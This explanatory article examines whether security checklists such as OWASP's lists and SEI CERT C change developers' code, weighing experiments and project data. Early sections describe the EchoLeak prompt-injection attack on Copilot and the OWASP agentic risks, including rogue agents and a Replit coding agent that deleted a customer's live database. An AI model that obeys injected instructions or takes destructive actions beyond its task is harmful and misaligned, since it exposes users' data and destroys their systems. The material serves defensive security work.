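# Do voluntary security checklists change the AI agents that developers ship?

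## The checklists, their authors and the claim to be tested

Voluntary security guidance is published advice on building software that resists attack. No law, contract or customer requires developers to follow it. Practitioners have written such guidance for web applications and programming languages since the early 2000s, and since 2023 for software built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want developers to release software with fewer vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break the software's security policy, for example by reading another customer's records or running commands on a company's server.

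The newest guidance concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. If a customer complains about a late parcel, a chatbot can write a reply, while an agent can also look up the order, issue a refund and email the warehouse. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and the model receives it in the same stream as its owner's instructions. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system treats as instructions. In 2025 researchers described an attack called EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking anything. Developers can add safeguards that limit what an agent can do, such as an approval step before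 a payment, a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, or a permission rule.

The first widely promoted list of security risks for agents appeared in December 2025, too recently to have much of a record. Security guidance for ordinary software goes back two decades, and its record is the best available clue to the effect the agent lists will have.

### Risk lists, checklists and coding standards

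Much of this guidance comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free documents and tools. OWASP released the first version of its Developer Guide in 2002 and its best-known publication, the OWASP Top 10, in 2003. The Top 10 is a risk list, which ranks the main dangers to web applications to raise awareness of them. One is broken access control, where a program lets users reach data or functions they are not authorized to use. A developer cannot tick off such a danger as a completed step, although people often call the Top 10 a checklist.

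A checklist proper is a set of items that a developer or reviewer ticks off for a given piece of software. A typical item is to check incoming data on the server, where an attacker cannot switch the check off, and not only in the user's browser. OWASP (2010) issued a 12-page checklist, the Secure Coding Practices Quick Reference Guide, and presented it as independent of any particular technology. It has since archived the project and moved its checklists into the Developer Guide. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is longer and more demanding. It consists of requirements that a tester can verify, sorted into three levels so that a bank can hold itself to more of them than a hobby site does.

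Coding standards are even more detailed. They are sets of rules about how code may be written, and a given piece of code either meets or violates each rule. SEI CERT C, the main security coding standard for the C programming language, comes from the CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Robert Seacord wrote the 2008 and 2014 editions while he worked there, according to *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (Bagnara, 2017), and the second edition had 98 rules. SEI CERT now offers a 2016 edition as a free download and maintains a working version online, which outsiders may contribute to once the institute has verified their expertise.

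The differences matter for measuring an effect. A program can search a million lines of code for violations of a coding rule, but finding out whether a team worked through a checklist takes an inspection or an interview. A risk list may change only what a developer worries about.

### One rule, before and after

The CERT rule FIO30-C shows how concrete this guidance can get. FIO stands for the chapter on input and output. SEI CERT numbers its rules from 30 upwards and uses lower numbers for recommendations, which it does not treat as compulsory.

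In C, the function `fprintf` prints text according to a template known as a format string. Within the template, sequences that start with a percent sign act as small commands: `%s` inserts a piece of text, `%x` prints a number in hexadecimal, and `%n` writes a number into memory. SEI CERT's *FIO30-C. Exclude user input from format strings* prohibits using text from outside the program as the template. The institute's example is a function that reports a failed login. In shortened form:

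```c
char msg[300];
snprintf(msg, sizeof msg, "%s cannot be authenticated.\n", user);
fprintf(stderr, msg);
```

The second line puts the user's name into a message, which is harmless. The third line then hands the whole message to `fprintf` as a template, including whatever the visitor typed as a name. Nothing goes wrong for a visitor called Alice. A visitor who types `%x%x%x%x` makes the program print pieces of its own memory, and one who types `%n` can make it write to memory, which a skilled attacker can develop into full control of the program. The repair is to keep the template fixed and pass the name separately, as data:

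```c
fprintf(stderr, "%s cannot be authenticated.\n", user);
```

Percent signs in the name now appear as ordinary characters. Real programs have contained this mistake, including Ettercap, a network analysis tool, and a component of the file-sharing software Samba.

A team with old code may find thousands of violations and has to start somewhere, so SEI CERT gives each rule a priority:

priority = severity × likelihood × remediation cost

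Each factor runs from 1 to 3. Severity is 1 if a violation can crash the program, 2 if it can leak or corrupt data, and 3 if it can let an attacker run arbitrary code. Likelihood is how probable it is that a violation leads to an exploitable vulnerability. The last factor's name is confusing because a high score means the repair is easy. A rule scores 1 if tools can neither detect violations accurately nor repair them without risk of breaking the program, 2 if they can do one, and 3 if they can do both. FIO30-C scores 3 for both severity and likelihood, and tools can detect violations but not reliably repair them, so its priority is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 out of a possible 27. Priorities of 12 and above make up Level 1, those from 6 to 9 Level 2, and the rest Level 3. The ranking is for cleaning up existing code, and the institute expects new code to follow every rule.

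Guidance can affect developers who have never read it if their tools detect violations. SEI CERT lists fifteen analysis tools for FIO30-C, including GCC, a free and widely used compiler that warns about violations when the developer turns on a particular option. If a toolmaker turns such an option on for everyone, the protection becomes a secure default, which means a framework or tool keeps it on unless the developer turns it off.

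Bagnara objected that automatic analysis cannot readily check many CERT C rules as written, that essentially one person produced the standard, and that its text, kept on a shared wiki, could change overnight. Bagnara belongs to the working group behind MISRA C, a competing standard, which the same paper recommends. But the objection about automatic checking has support elsewhere. In 2009 the international committee for the C language, which had encouraged the CERT work, set up a group to write secure coding rules that tools could enforce, and ISO published the result in 2013.

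### The lists for AI

OWASP brought the risk-list format to AI in 2023 with its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. The top three entries in the third edition, released in August 2026, are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. SC Media reported the remaining entries as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of the model's output. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical form in which many applications store text for a model to search.

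The list for agents is a separate document. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from a security vendor, the LLM list applies where a model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies where the model can take actions that have consequences, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. OWASP announced the agentic list in a press release of 10 December 2025 and launched it at a security summit in London. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, cites a publicly known incident for six of the ten entries.

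| Code | Risk | In a phrase | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent operate beyond its intended scope | |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned component while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
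| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input ends up running as code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted text in stored memory distorts later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through linked automated steps | |
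| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or departs from its task | Replit |

MCP, in the fourth row, is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. In the Replit case, the best known, the company's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025.

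The agentic list also includes a general principle, "least agency", which Aikido, another security vendor, summarises as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe and bounded tasks. A compiler can find a format string that breaks FIO30-C, but somebody has to decide how much autonomy a refund agent needs, and two competent developers may well disagree. A more basic difference is that the cure for format strings works because C lets the programmer keep template and data apart. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent separation. The 2026 LLM list therefore advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

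OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, released on 10 November 2026, offers developers, security architects and defenders more than a ranking. It covers architecture, identity and access controls, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. Two other OWASP projects are close to formal standards. In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which aims to enforce limits on agents at runtime. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide, has by its own account shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. Voluntary advice can therefore end up in texts that regulators and customers rely on.

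### Who writes them and how an entry gets in

Volunteers write the OWASP lists, and many of them work for companies that sell security products. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers with input to the agentic list; the figure in the launch post was hundreds. Among the people who led the work, Keren Katz worked for the security vendor Tenable and John Sotiropoulos for the IT company Kainos. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at the security vendor Exabeam. The reviewers included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Oracle, and the technology chief of Zenity, which sells security for agents. Vendors also sponsor the work, and OWASP (2026) announced four new corporate sponsors in the same release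 as the latest LLM list.

Such a list would be hard to write without these people, since they see more attacks than almost anyone else. They also gain when buyers take the dangers seriously. In one of the endorsements that OWASP published with the agentic list, the endorser went straight from the list's risks to its own product. This is a reason to ask how the entries were ranked and against what evidence, though it doesn't make any entry wrong.

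Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the agentic list went through a public draft, thousands of comments and expert review. Their post gives incidents as examples of the entries, not as counts. Until 2026, the LLM list was based only on practitioners' votes. That year the project also collected 7,714 incident records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. OWASP's announcement describes this as a test of expert opinion against real incidents but does not give the weight of each. Two vendors that described the list document, Invicti and ReversingLabs, both report that the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did this so that a single noisy year of data would not override practitioners' collective judgement.

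The vote and the incident records disagreed about the top entry, prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. The list's authors explain that teams work hard to defend against prompt injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count would look the same if attacks were rarer than practitioners fear or if victims seldom reported them. The same explanation could also justify including any other risk with few recorded incidents. By contrast, voters placed misinformation near the bottom, the incident records placed it near the top, and it came out seventh. The ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, with some correction from incidents.

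### From publication to less harm

The authors of the older guidance made strong claims for it. The publisher's description of Seacord's *The CERT C Secure Coding Standard* (2008) promised that the guidelines, "if uniformly applied", would eliminate the coding errors behind buffer overflows, format string vulnerabilities and other common flaws. OWASP likewise stated that implementing its Secure Coding Practices would mitigate the most common flaws in software. Both claims start from the point where somebody has already done what the document recommends. For a published list to protect anyone, a longer chain has to hold:

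1. Developers hear of the guidance.
2. They take it up. Uptake here means that a developer or organisation says it uses the guidance, which does not show that anyone carried out the items.
3. They apply it correctly. Application means that someone actually carried out the items in the software.
4. The software they release contains fewer vulnerabilities.
5. Fewer people come to harm.

A checklist's effect shrinks at each step between publication and correct use. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all developers hear of a list, half of those adopt it, and half of those apply it correctly. The guidance then protects one project in eight. If it removes half of the vulnerabilities in those projects, and projects are otherwise alike, the total falls by about 6 per cent. Guidance could therefore work very well in a laboratory and still have almost no visible effect on national statistics.

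Studies of the subject disagree partly because they look at different parts of the chain. Surveys and interviews cover awareness and uptake, but they depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. The 10,000 downloads that OWASP counted in the first 48 hours of the 2026 LLM list are even weaker evidence, since a download shows only interest. In an experiment, the researcher gives participants the guidance, so their awareness of it is guaranteed. The researcher can observe whether they apply it and how many flaws remain in a short exercise, but not whether the same people would apply it at work with a deadline approaching.

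Comparisons of real projects get closer to released software. Researchers look for signs that a project applied certain practices, then count the vulnerabilities others have recorded for it. These comparisons can suffer from reporting bias, in which closely watched software shows more vulnerabilities because people find more of them. A careful project may therefore look worse than a careless one. Such studies often report an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. When the outcome is common, this can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 90 per cent of one group of projects and 80 per cent of another have a recorded vulnerability, the odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. The odds ratio is 2.25, although the first percentage is only an eighth larger than the second.

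Public vulnerability records cover the whole industry and can show whether a type of flaw became rarer over the years, but they rarely show whether the developers responsible had seen a checklist. They also usually don't link a flaw to a rule. SEI CERT tags a vulnerability with one of its rules only when analysts can examine the source code and determine the cause, and it concedes that the resulting records are sparse. Cases in which a government or company made guidance compulsory show how developers apply it when they can't choose whether to adopt it. Inspecting released AI agents shows which safeguards are present, but not whether a checklist influenced them.

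Harm is the hardest part to observe. Incident databases contain only what victims and researchers chose to report. Harm also may not fall as much as vulnerabilities do, because an attacker who needs only one vulnerability can still use those that remain after a developer fixes half of them.

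## Experiments that gave developers guidance and measured what they did

When researchers assign guidance at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the guidance and not from the kind of person who seeks it out. Such experiments are scarce. *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory* (Ryan, Stol and Roedig, 2023) reports a search of 23 leading research venues for work on aids to secure coding. Among more than 100 papers published since 2016, the search found 16 in which recruited participants did a coding-related task. Only one of the 16 gave participants a security checklist. Most of the others tested programming libraries, warnings, analysis tools or a plain request for secure code.

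### A code review with and without a checklist

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran the checklist experiment online with 150 volunteers. It was about code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. The volunteers reviewed 160 lines of Java that let people register for a web service, and the researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. If the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that runs so fast that attackers can try enormous numbers of guesses.

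Of the 150 volunteers, 71 per cent had at least three years of professional experience and 65 per cent reviewed code daily. One group of 33 received an ordinary request to review the code. A second group of 41 also learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and read a definition of a vulnerability. A third group of 35 received the same security instruction and a checklist of 22 questions, which the researchers had cut down from the 78 items in OWASP's code review guide. The last group of 41 received the security instruction and a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this code. Reviewers with a checklist answered each question with yes, no or irrelevant, and the website warned them if they left any unanswered.

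| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item list | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored 7-item list | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The percentages follow from the counts; the published table misprints the last one as 61 per cent.

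The instruction made a very large difference, and neither checklist clearly improved on it, even though the test favored the checklists. The researchers chose flaws that the OWASP list covers. The seven-item version was shorter and better targeted than any list a real team is likely to have, because the people who wrote it knew what was wrong with the code.

Reviewers' comments help explain the result. In the uninstructed group, the only person who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this mistake. Others in that group said they had been thinking about readability or structure. Of the 76 people who had a list, 32 found it helpful, and some described reading an item, going back to the code and seeing what they had missed. But 15 of those who spotted MD5 already knew that it was weak. Lack of knowledge was the usual explanation among those who missed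 it despite having a list, and one of them had looked at MD5 and judged it a good choice. Four reviewers complained that the list was not specific enough on this point. The CERT rule on format strings, by contrast, names the dangerous function and shows the fix.

A few reviewers read the checklist only after finishing, or ignored it. When all reviewers had the instruction, they were more likely to find the logged password if they spent longer on the review, were interrupted less and habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing code.

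### What "eight times" means, and what the groups could miss

Braz and colleagues state in their abstract that asking reviewers to focus on security multiplies the probability of detection by eight, but that figure is an odds ratio. Each reviewer had two flaws to find. The 33 reviewers who did not receive the instruction made 8 of 66 possible detections (12 per cent), while the 117 who received it made 127 of 234 (54 per cent).

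odds without the instruction = 8 / 58 ≈ 0.14

odds with the instruction = 127 / 107 ≈ 1.19

odds ratio ≈ 1.19 / 0.14 ≈ 8.6

ratio of probabilities ≈ 54 / 12 ≈ 4.5

A reviewer with the instruction was therefore about four and a half times as likely to find a given flaw, which is still an unusually large effect. The effect varied widely by flaw, with detection rising about threefold for MD5 and about fifteenfold for the logged password. Only one uninstructed reviewer, a bank employee, noticed the logged password, and the fifteenfold figure would have halved if one more had noticed it.

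The finding about the checklists is much less certain. Putting both checklist groups together gives 76 reviewers to compare with the 41 who had only the instruction. For the logged password, the rates were almost identical at 46 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for such a difference is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 41 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 76) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points in either direction. For MD5 the checklist groups did 2 points better, with a range from about 16 points worse to 21 points better. A list that raised detection from 46 to 66 per cent would be well worth having, and an experiment of this size had roughly an even chance of missing it. To detect a gain of 10 points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group. They calculated in advance that they needed 143 participants, but they acknowledge that this number applied to the question about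 the instruction and not to the one about the lists.

The experiment provides no evidence that a checklist helps reviewers who are already looking for security problems. It makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller, useful one.

### Asking for secure passwords

A longer series of experiments tested the bare request on people who had to write code themselves, in this case to store passwords. A well-built site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. When the user logs in again, the site repeats the calculation and compares the results. A good scheme first adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that a thief with a stolen database can't look up results computed in advance. It also uses a deliberately slow hash function, such as bcrypt, which slows down guessing.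 The researchers scored solutions on these points from 0 to 7, with 6 as the industry standard.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration function for a social network. They asked half to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming interfaces were to use. None of the 20 students in the second group stored passwords securely, and only two tried. In the first group, 14 tried and 12 achieved some security, which meant at least hashing the passwords. Nine students in the first group said they would have stored the passwords securely without being asked. Most of the nine were probably wrong, since only two of the 20 students who weren't asked tried, and this is a reason for caution about surveys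 in which developers describe their own habits.

Half of each group worked with Spring, a programming framework with ready-made password protection that the developer has to switch on. The rest had to assemble the protection from basic parts. Among the students asked for security, seven of the ten Spring users succeeded, and all seven scored 6. Five of the other ten succeeded, with scores from 2 to 6. Ready-made protection did not help the students who never thought of security. It plausibly improves the quality of the work once a developer has decided to do it, although the difference in scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

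Many students who had stored passwords insecurely said they would have taken more care for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired freelancers online for €100 or €200 and told them it was research only after the job. Forty-three freelancers delivered code, and the researchers left one out of the statistics because he had suspected a study. The freelancers did somewhat better than the students when nobody mentioned security, and about as well as the students when the client asked for it.

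| Participants | Hashed passwords in first submission, not asked | Hashed passwords in first submission, asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who believed the job was real, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers with access to AI assistants, 2026 | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

If a freelancer delivered a database that stored passwords in readable form, the supposed client then asked for secure storage. Eighteen freelancers received this second request, and 12 of them then hashed the passwords. One freelancer called the change "a piece of cake" and ten minutes later submitted a version that used MD5 without a salt.

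He was not unusual. Of the 13 freelancers who hashed passwords after the first request, five scored 6 and another five used unsalted MD5, which was also a planted flaw in the code review experiment. Several others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of them thought it "very tough to decrypt". These developers tried to protect the passwords because they were asked to, but the request did not give them the knowledge to do it well.

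In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) gave the task to 36 professional developers from various companies. They produced significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers, but the request for security and the choice of framework still had significant effects on them. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that freelancers who knew they were in a study behaved much like those who believed they had a real client. They also report that a request for security made a difference when 44 freelancers reviewed password code instead of writing it. The effect is probably not limited to students or laboratories, since it appears in so many groups, although one research group ran all of these studies and they all concern the same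 task.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the task with 80 freelancers in the first half of 2024, when ChatGPT was already in common use (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026; last row of the table). They split the freelancers into four groups of 20. In the group given no special instruction, four freelancers hashed the passwords in their first submission. Two did so in the group told only to use an AI assistant, 16 in the group asked for secure storage, and 14 in the group asked for secure storage and told to use AI. Of the 40 freelancers asked for secure storage, 19 reached the industry standard, compared with four of the other 40.

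Having an assistant that could suggest hashing was evidently not enough to ensure that developers used it. In a smaller laboratory study by the same team, a student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and it suggested bcrypt, a password-hashing function, along with several other measures. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt. Assistants have improved greatly since 2024 and may now hash passwords without being asked. Experiments on the models themselves can test this more directly.

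The extra instruction to use AI made no clear difference between the assigned groups, and that comparison is the only fair test. Within the group given both instructions, all 13 freelancers who used an assistant hashed the passwords, while six of the seven who did not use one stored them in readable form or the equivalent. But the freelancers decided for themselves whether to follow the instruction about AI, and someone who skips one instruction may well skip the other.

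Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, tested whether developers would remember security if they first had to write down how their code should behave. They recruited 138 people online and had 61 of them write such a specification before coding. Those 61 scored an average of 1.03 out of 7, compared with 0.47 for the others. Only two participants reached the industry standard. The team concluded that lists of what developers must do are not working, but nobody in the experiment received a list. Official password guidance existed, and the low scores suggest that most participants didn't know about it or didn't think to consult it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect the guidance would have had on developers who were given it.

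### Advice at the moment of the mistake

Gorski and colleagues (2018) tested advice that developers did not have to look for. They altered PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, so that it displayed a warning and advice when someone used it insecurely. They randomly gave 53 developers either the altered or the original version and asked them to write code that encrypts data and stores the keys. Naiakshina and colleagues report in the freelancer paper that 73 per cent of those who received the warning and advice improved their insecure code.

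The percentage covers only people who had already made a mistake, so it is not comparable with the 54 per cent in the code review experiment. Some of them might have noticed the problem without help. Still, nearly three-quarters is a high rate of response to written advice. A warning might work better than a checklist because it appears only when something is wrong, concerns code the developer has just written, and comes with a suggestion. With a checklist, the developer has to work out which items apply. A warning and a checklist item can have the same content, though, as when a compiler warns about a violation of the CERT rule on format strings.

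Where developers look for help also affects how secure their code is. Acar and colleagues (2016) gave 54 people four security-related tasks in an unfinished Android app. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A second group could use only books, a third only the official documentation, and a fourth anything. The Stack Overflow group wrote the least secure code.

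In the student password study, everyone who stored passwords securely had copied code. Ryan and colleagues point out that this doesn't conflict with Acar's finding, because that finding concerned a single website. Developers copy what they find, and the security of their code depends on the quality of what they copy. In a later experiment with 256 programmers, Acar's team compared five encryption libraries. Simple libraries helped, but developers also needed documentation with plenty of examples. In a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer wrongly believed the code was secure.

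In the laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues, the researchers asked one student to use an AI tool but did not ask for security. The student looked up hashing anyway and read OWASP's Password Storage Cheat Sheet, which recommends a function called Argon2id. The page had no code to copy, so the student went to Stack Overflow and then had Microsoft Copilot generate some. The resulting code earned the only perfect score in the study. This is a single case, and the student already knew enough to go looking, but it suggests that written guidance can be valuable to a motivated reader, and that a recommendation without an example leaves the reader to find code somewhere less reliable.

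### Does the list add anything to the reminder?

The code review and password experiments suggest that developers need someone to draw their attention to security, and that a list adds little once this has happened. An experiment on professional ethics seems consistent with this. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 awkward situations in an imagined new job. About half of the participants saw the code of ethics, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other participants in any of the situations.

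The control group in this experiment also received a reminder that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The experiment therefore compared a reminder with a reminder plus a document, much as the code review experiment did, and again the document made no visible difference.

Some of the situations left little room for improvement. In one, participants chose between copying work data to a personal drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Of the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. In other cases the groups were too small to show much. On another question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals with the code and 50 per cent of those without it chose the same option. With 11 questions tested, a gap of this size can easily arise by chance, and the students showed no similar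 gap. Participants also only said what they would do. A code of ethics is much more general than a security checklist, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a document that tells a developer which function to avoid.

Nineteen students recognised a situation modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than principles do, but they had not assigned anyone to know about the scandal, so other differences between the students could explain the result. OWASP's list for agents includes some principles and some cases, with incidents attached to several of its risks.

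Older studies of code inspection had mixed results. An inspection is a more formal kind of review, with defined roles and meetings, and researchers have often compared inspectors who had a checklist with inspectors who read however they liked. According to Braz and colleagues' summary, Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist discovered more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Rong and colleagues also found that checklists helped guide students through a code review. But Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in a similar comparison, and neither did two research teams that had people inspect written software requirements.

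In the favourable inspection studies, even inspectors without a checklist knew that their job was to find defects, so the checklist must have done more than draw attention to them. Perhaps it showed students where to look, which experienced reviewers would have known already. That would fit with the code review experiment, where most participants were professionals and many who found MD5 said they had recognised it at once. However, the inspection studies mostly concerned ordinary defects and their results were mixed, so they can't show that a security checklist would help even beginners.

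The password experiments suggest that a checklist's content could matter. Five freelancers tried to protect passwords but chose unsalted MD5. An instruction such as "use bcrypt, which adds a salt for you" addresses that mistake directly, while a reminder to be secure does not. None of the password results described here compares requests for security with and without such an instruction, so the benefit of specific instructions is unknown. It could be considerable for developers who are willing but poorly informed.

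The effect of the list is also hard to separate from that of the reminder in practice. In the code review experiment, everyone who received a list had also received the instruction, so nobody knows how the list would have performed alone. At many companies no one tells reviewers to look for security problems, and a checklist may be the first sign that anybody cares about them. Some of the large effect of attention would then be due to the list, even if one sentence from a manager could have achieved the same. Outside the laboratory, one study linked a completed OWASP checklist to fewer vulnerabilities in bug-bounty reports, but it did not assign the checklist at random.

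### What a short task leaves out

Participants in these experiments saw the guidance once and acted on it the same day, or within a few days in the case of the freelancers. Developers who use a checklist at work see it with every change, and by the fiftieth review they may know it by heart or tick the boxes without reading. The reminder "Look for security problems" had a strong effect on people who had just read it for the first time, but it may soon stop working for a team that puts it at the top of every review form. If a checklist holds attention for longer than a reminder does, an online task would not show the checklist's main advantage.

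The code was also unusual, with two vulnerabilities in 160 lines, and every reviewer had the same flawed code. Most changes that reviewers see at work contain no serious vulnerability, which makes it harder to stay alert. Alert reviewers may also raise more false alarms, which take up time and can make colleagues less willing to listen. The detection rates don't measure either problem. Reviewers who trust a list may also pay less attention to flaws that aren't on it, but the experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had made sure that the OWASP items covered both vulnerabilities.

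Of the 522 people who opened the code review experiment, 357 never finished, and the researchers excluded another 15 whose answers looked careless. Those who remained were probably more patient and more interested in the subject than the average developer. If a long checklist drove away more of the impatient reviewers than a short instruction did, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable, and the checklist would look more effective than it is.

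Finally, after a reviewer spots a vulnerability, someone still has to agree that it matters, find the time to fix it and avoid breaking anything else. In the freelancer study, participants spent a median of about three extra hours on the client's second request, and one asked for another €20. A real client may decide not to pay for the extra work.

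## Comparisons of projects that followed the guidance with projects that did not

Comparisons of real projects cover months of work and software that strangers attack, but nobody assigned the guidance at random.

### A 202-item checklist at one company

The master's thesis *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020) provides an unusually direct comparison. It covers a technology company with operations in Estonia and about 300 software engineers. In 2018 the company began to organise new work into temporary projects and adopted all 202 items of OWASP's Secure Coding Practices checklist unchanged. Teams were supposed to complete the checklist before handing a new feature over for maintenance. Since 2015 the company had run a private bug bounty programme, inviting outside researchers to attack its software and paying them for valid reports. By the end of 2019 it had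 accepted 522 reports and paid $366,100.

Šmarjov matched these reports to 78 projects on the company's web application. Teams had filled in the checklist for 45 of the projects.

| | Projects | At least one reported vulnerability | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist filled in | 45 | 10 (22%) | 35 |
| No checklist | 33 | 15 (45%) | 18 |

The odds ratio and its 95 per cent interval follow from the four counts:

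odds ratio = (15 / 18) / (10 / 35) ≈ 2.92

standard error of its logarithm = √(1/15 + 1/18 + 1/10 + 1/35) ≈ 0.50

interval = exp(ln 2.92 ± 1.96 × 0.50) ≈ 1.1 to 7.8

The data are therefore consistent with both a very large difference and almost none. Šmarjov concluded that a report was 2.92 times as likely without the checklist, but the ratio of the percentages is only about 2. If the checklist made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.03). One more report against a checklist project would have raised that figure to 5.2 per cent, just above the customary threshold of 5 per cent.

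Projects with a checklist also did better on other measures. They had an average of 0.38 reported vulnerabilities, compared with 1.12 for projects without one. Among the 25 projects with at least one report, the vulnerabilities in checklist projects were less severe on average and earned smaller bounties.

If the checklist caused the whole gap, the company would have one fewer project with a reported vulnerability for about every four checklists it completed. That would be well worth an afternoon's work, but less clearly worth the time a team would need to investigate all 202 items properly.

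### What else could explain the gap

The company expected every team to complete the checklist, but 33 did not. A team that skips a required step may be short of time or not very interested in security, and either could lead to more vulnerabilities. Šmarjov also discarded checklists that were empty or that the responsible person admitted filling in incorrectly. This makes sense for studying the effect of proper use, but it removes some careless users from the checklist group.

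There is some evidence that the checklist is more than a sign of a careful team. The company also ran security training, in which groups of developers defended a small network against attacks. One would expect careful teams to do both, but Šmarjov found no significant link between training and use of the checklist, though he thought errors in his data might explain this. When he adjusted for the number and proportion of trained developers on each project, the checklist's association with the number of reported vulnerabilities fell only from 0.74 to 0.63 per project. Training had a similar association of its own. Outsiders reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 50 projects with a trained leader and 13 of the 28 without one.

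Time is a more serious problem. A project that finished in the summer of 2018 had almost a year and a half to attract reports before the data end in December 2019. One that finished in November 2019 had a few weeks. If teams took up the checklist gradually, the checklist projects would tend to be newer. Suppose that all projects are equally secure and that reports arrive at the same steady rate. The share of projects without a report then shrinks exponentially with time, and the observed shares imply

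time with checklist / time without = ln(35/45) / ln(18/33) ≈ 0.41

Exposure time alone would produce the whole gap if projects without a checklist had been live for 12 months and projects with one for 5. Šmarjov collected the projects' dates but did not include exposure time in the analysis. Dates could also affect the severity result, because the share of high-severity reports fell across the whole programme over the years.

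Nobody checked whether the teams had done the items they ticked. Teams probably ticked some items they hadn't done, which would make a useful list look less effective than it is. But the form could also have worked mainly as a reminder. Šmarjov expected a generic checklist to help by periodically prompting developers to think about security. This would fit with the code review experiment, where a prompt alone did about as well as a prompt with a list. No team at the Estonian company received the prompt without the list, so the effect of the reminder can't be separated from the effect of the list's contents.

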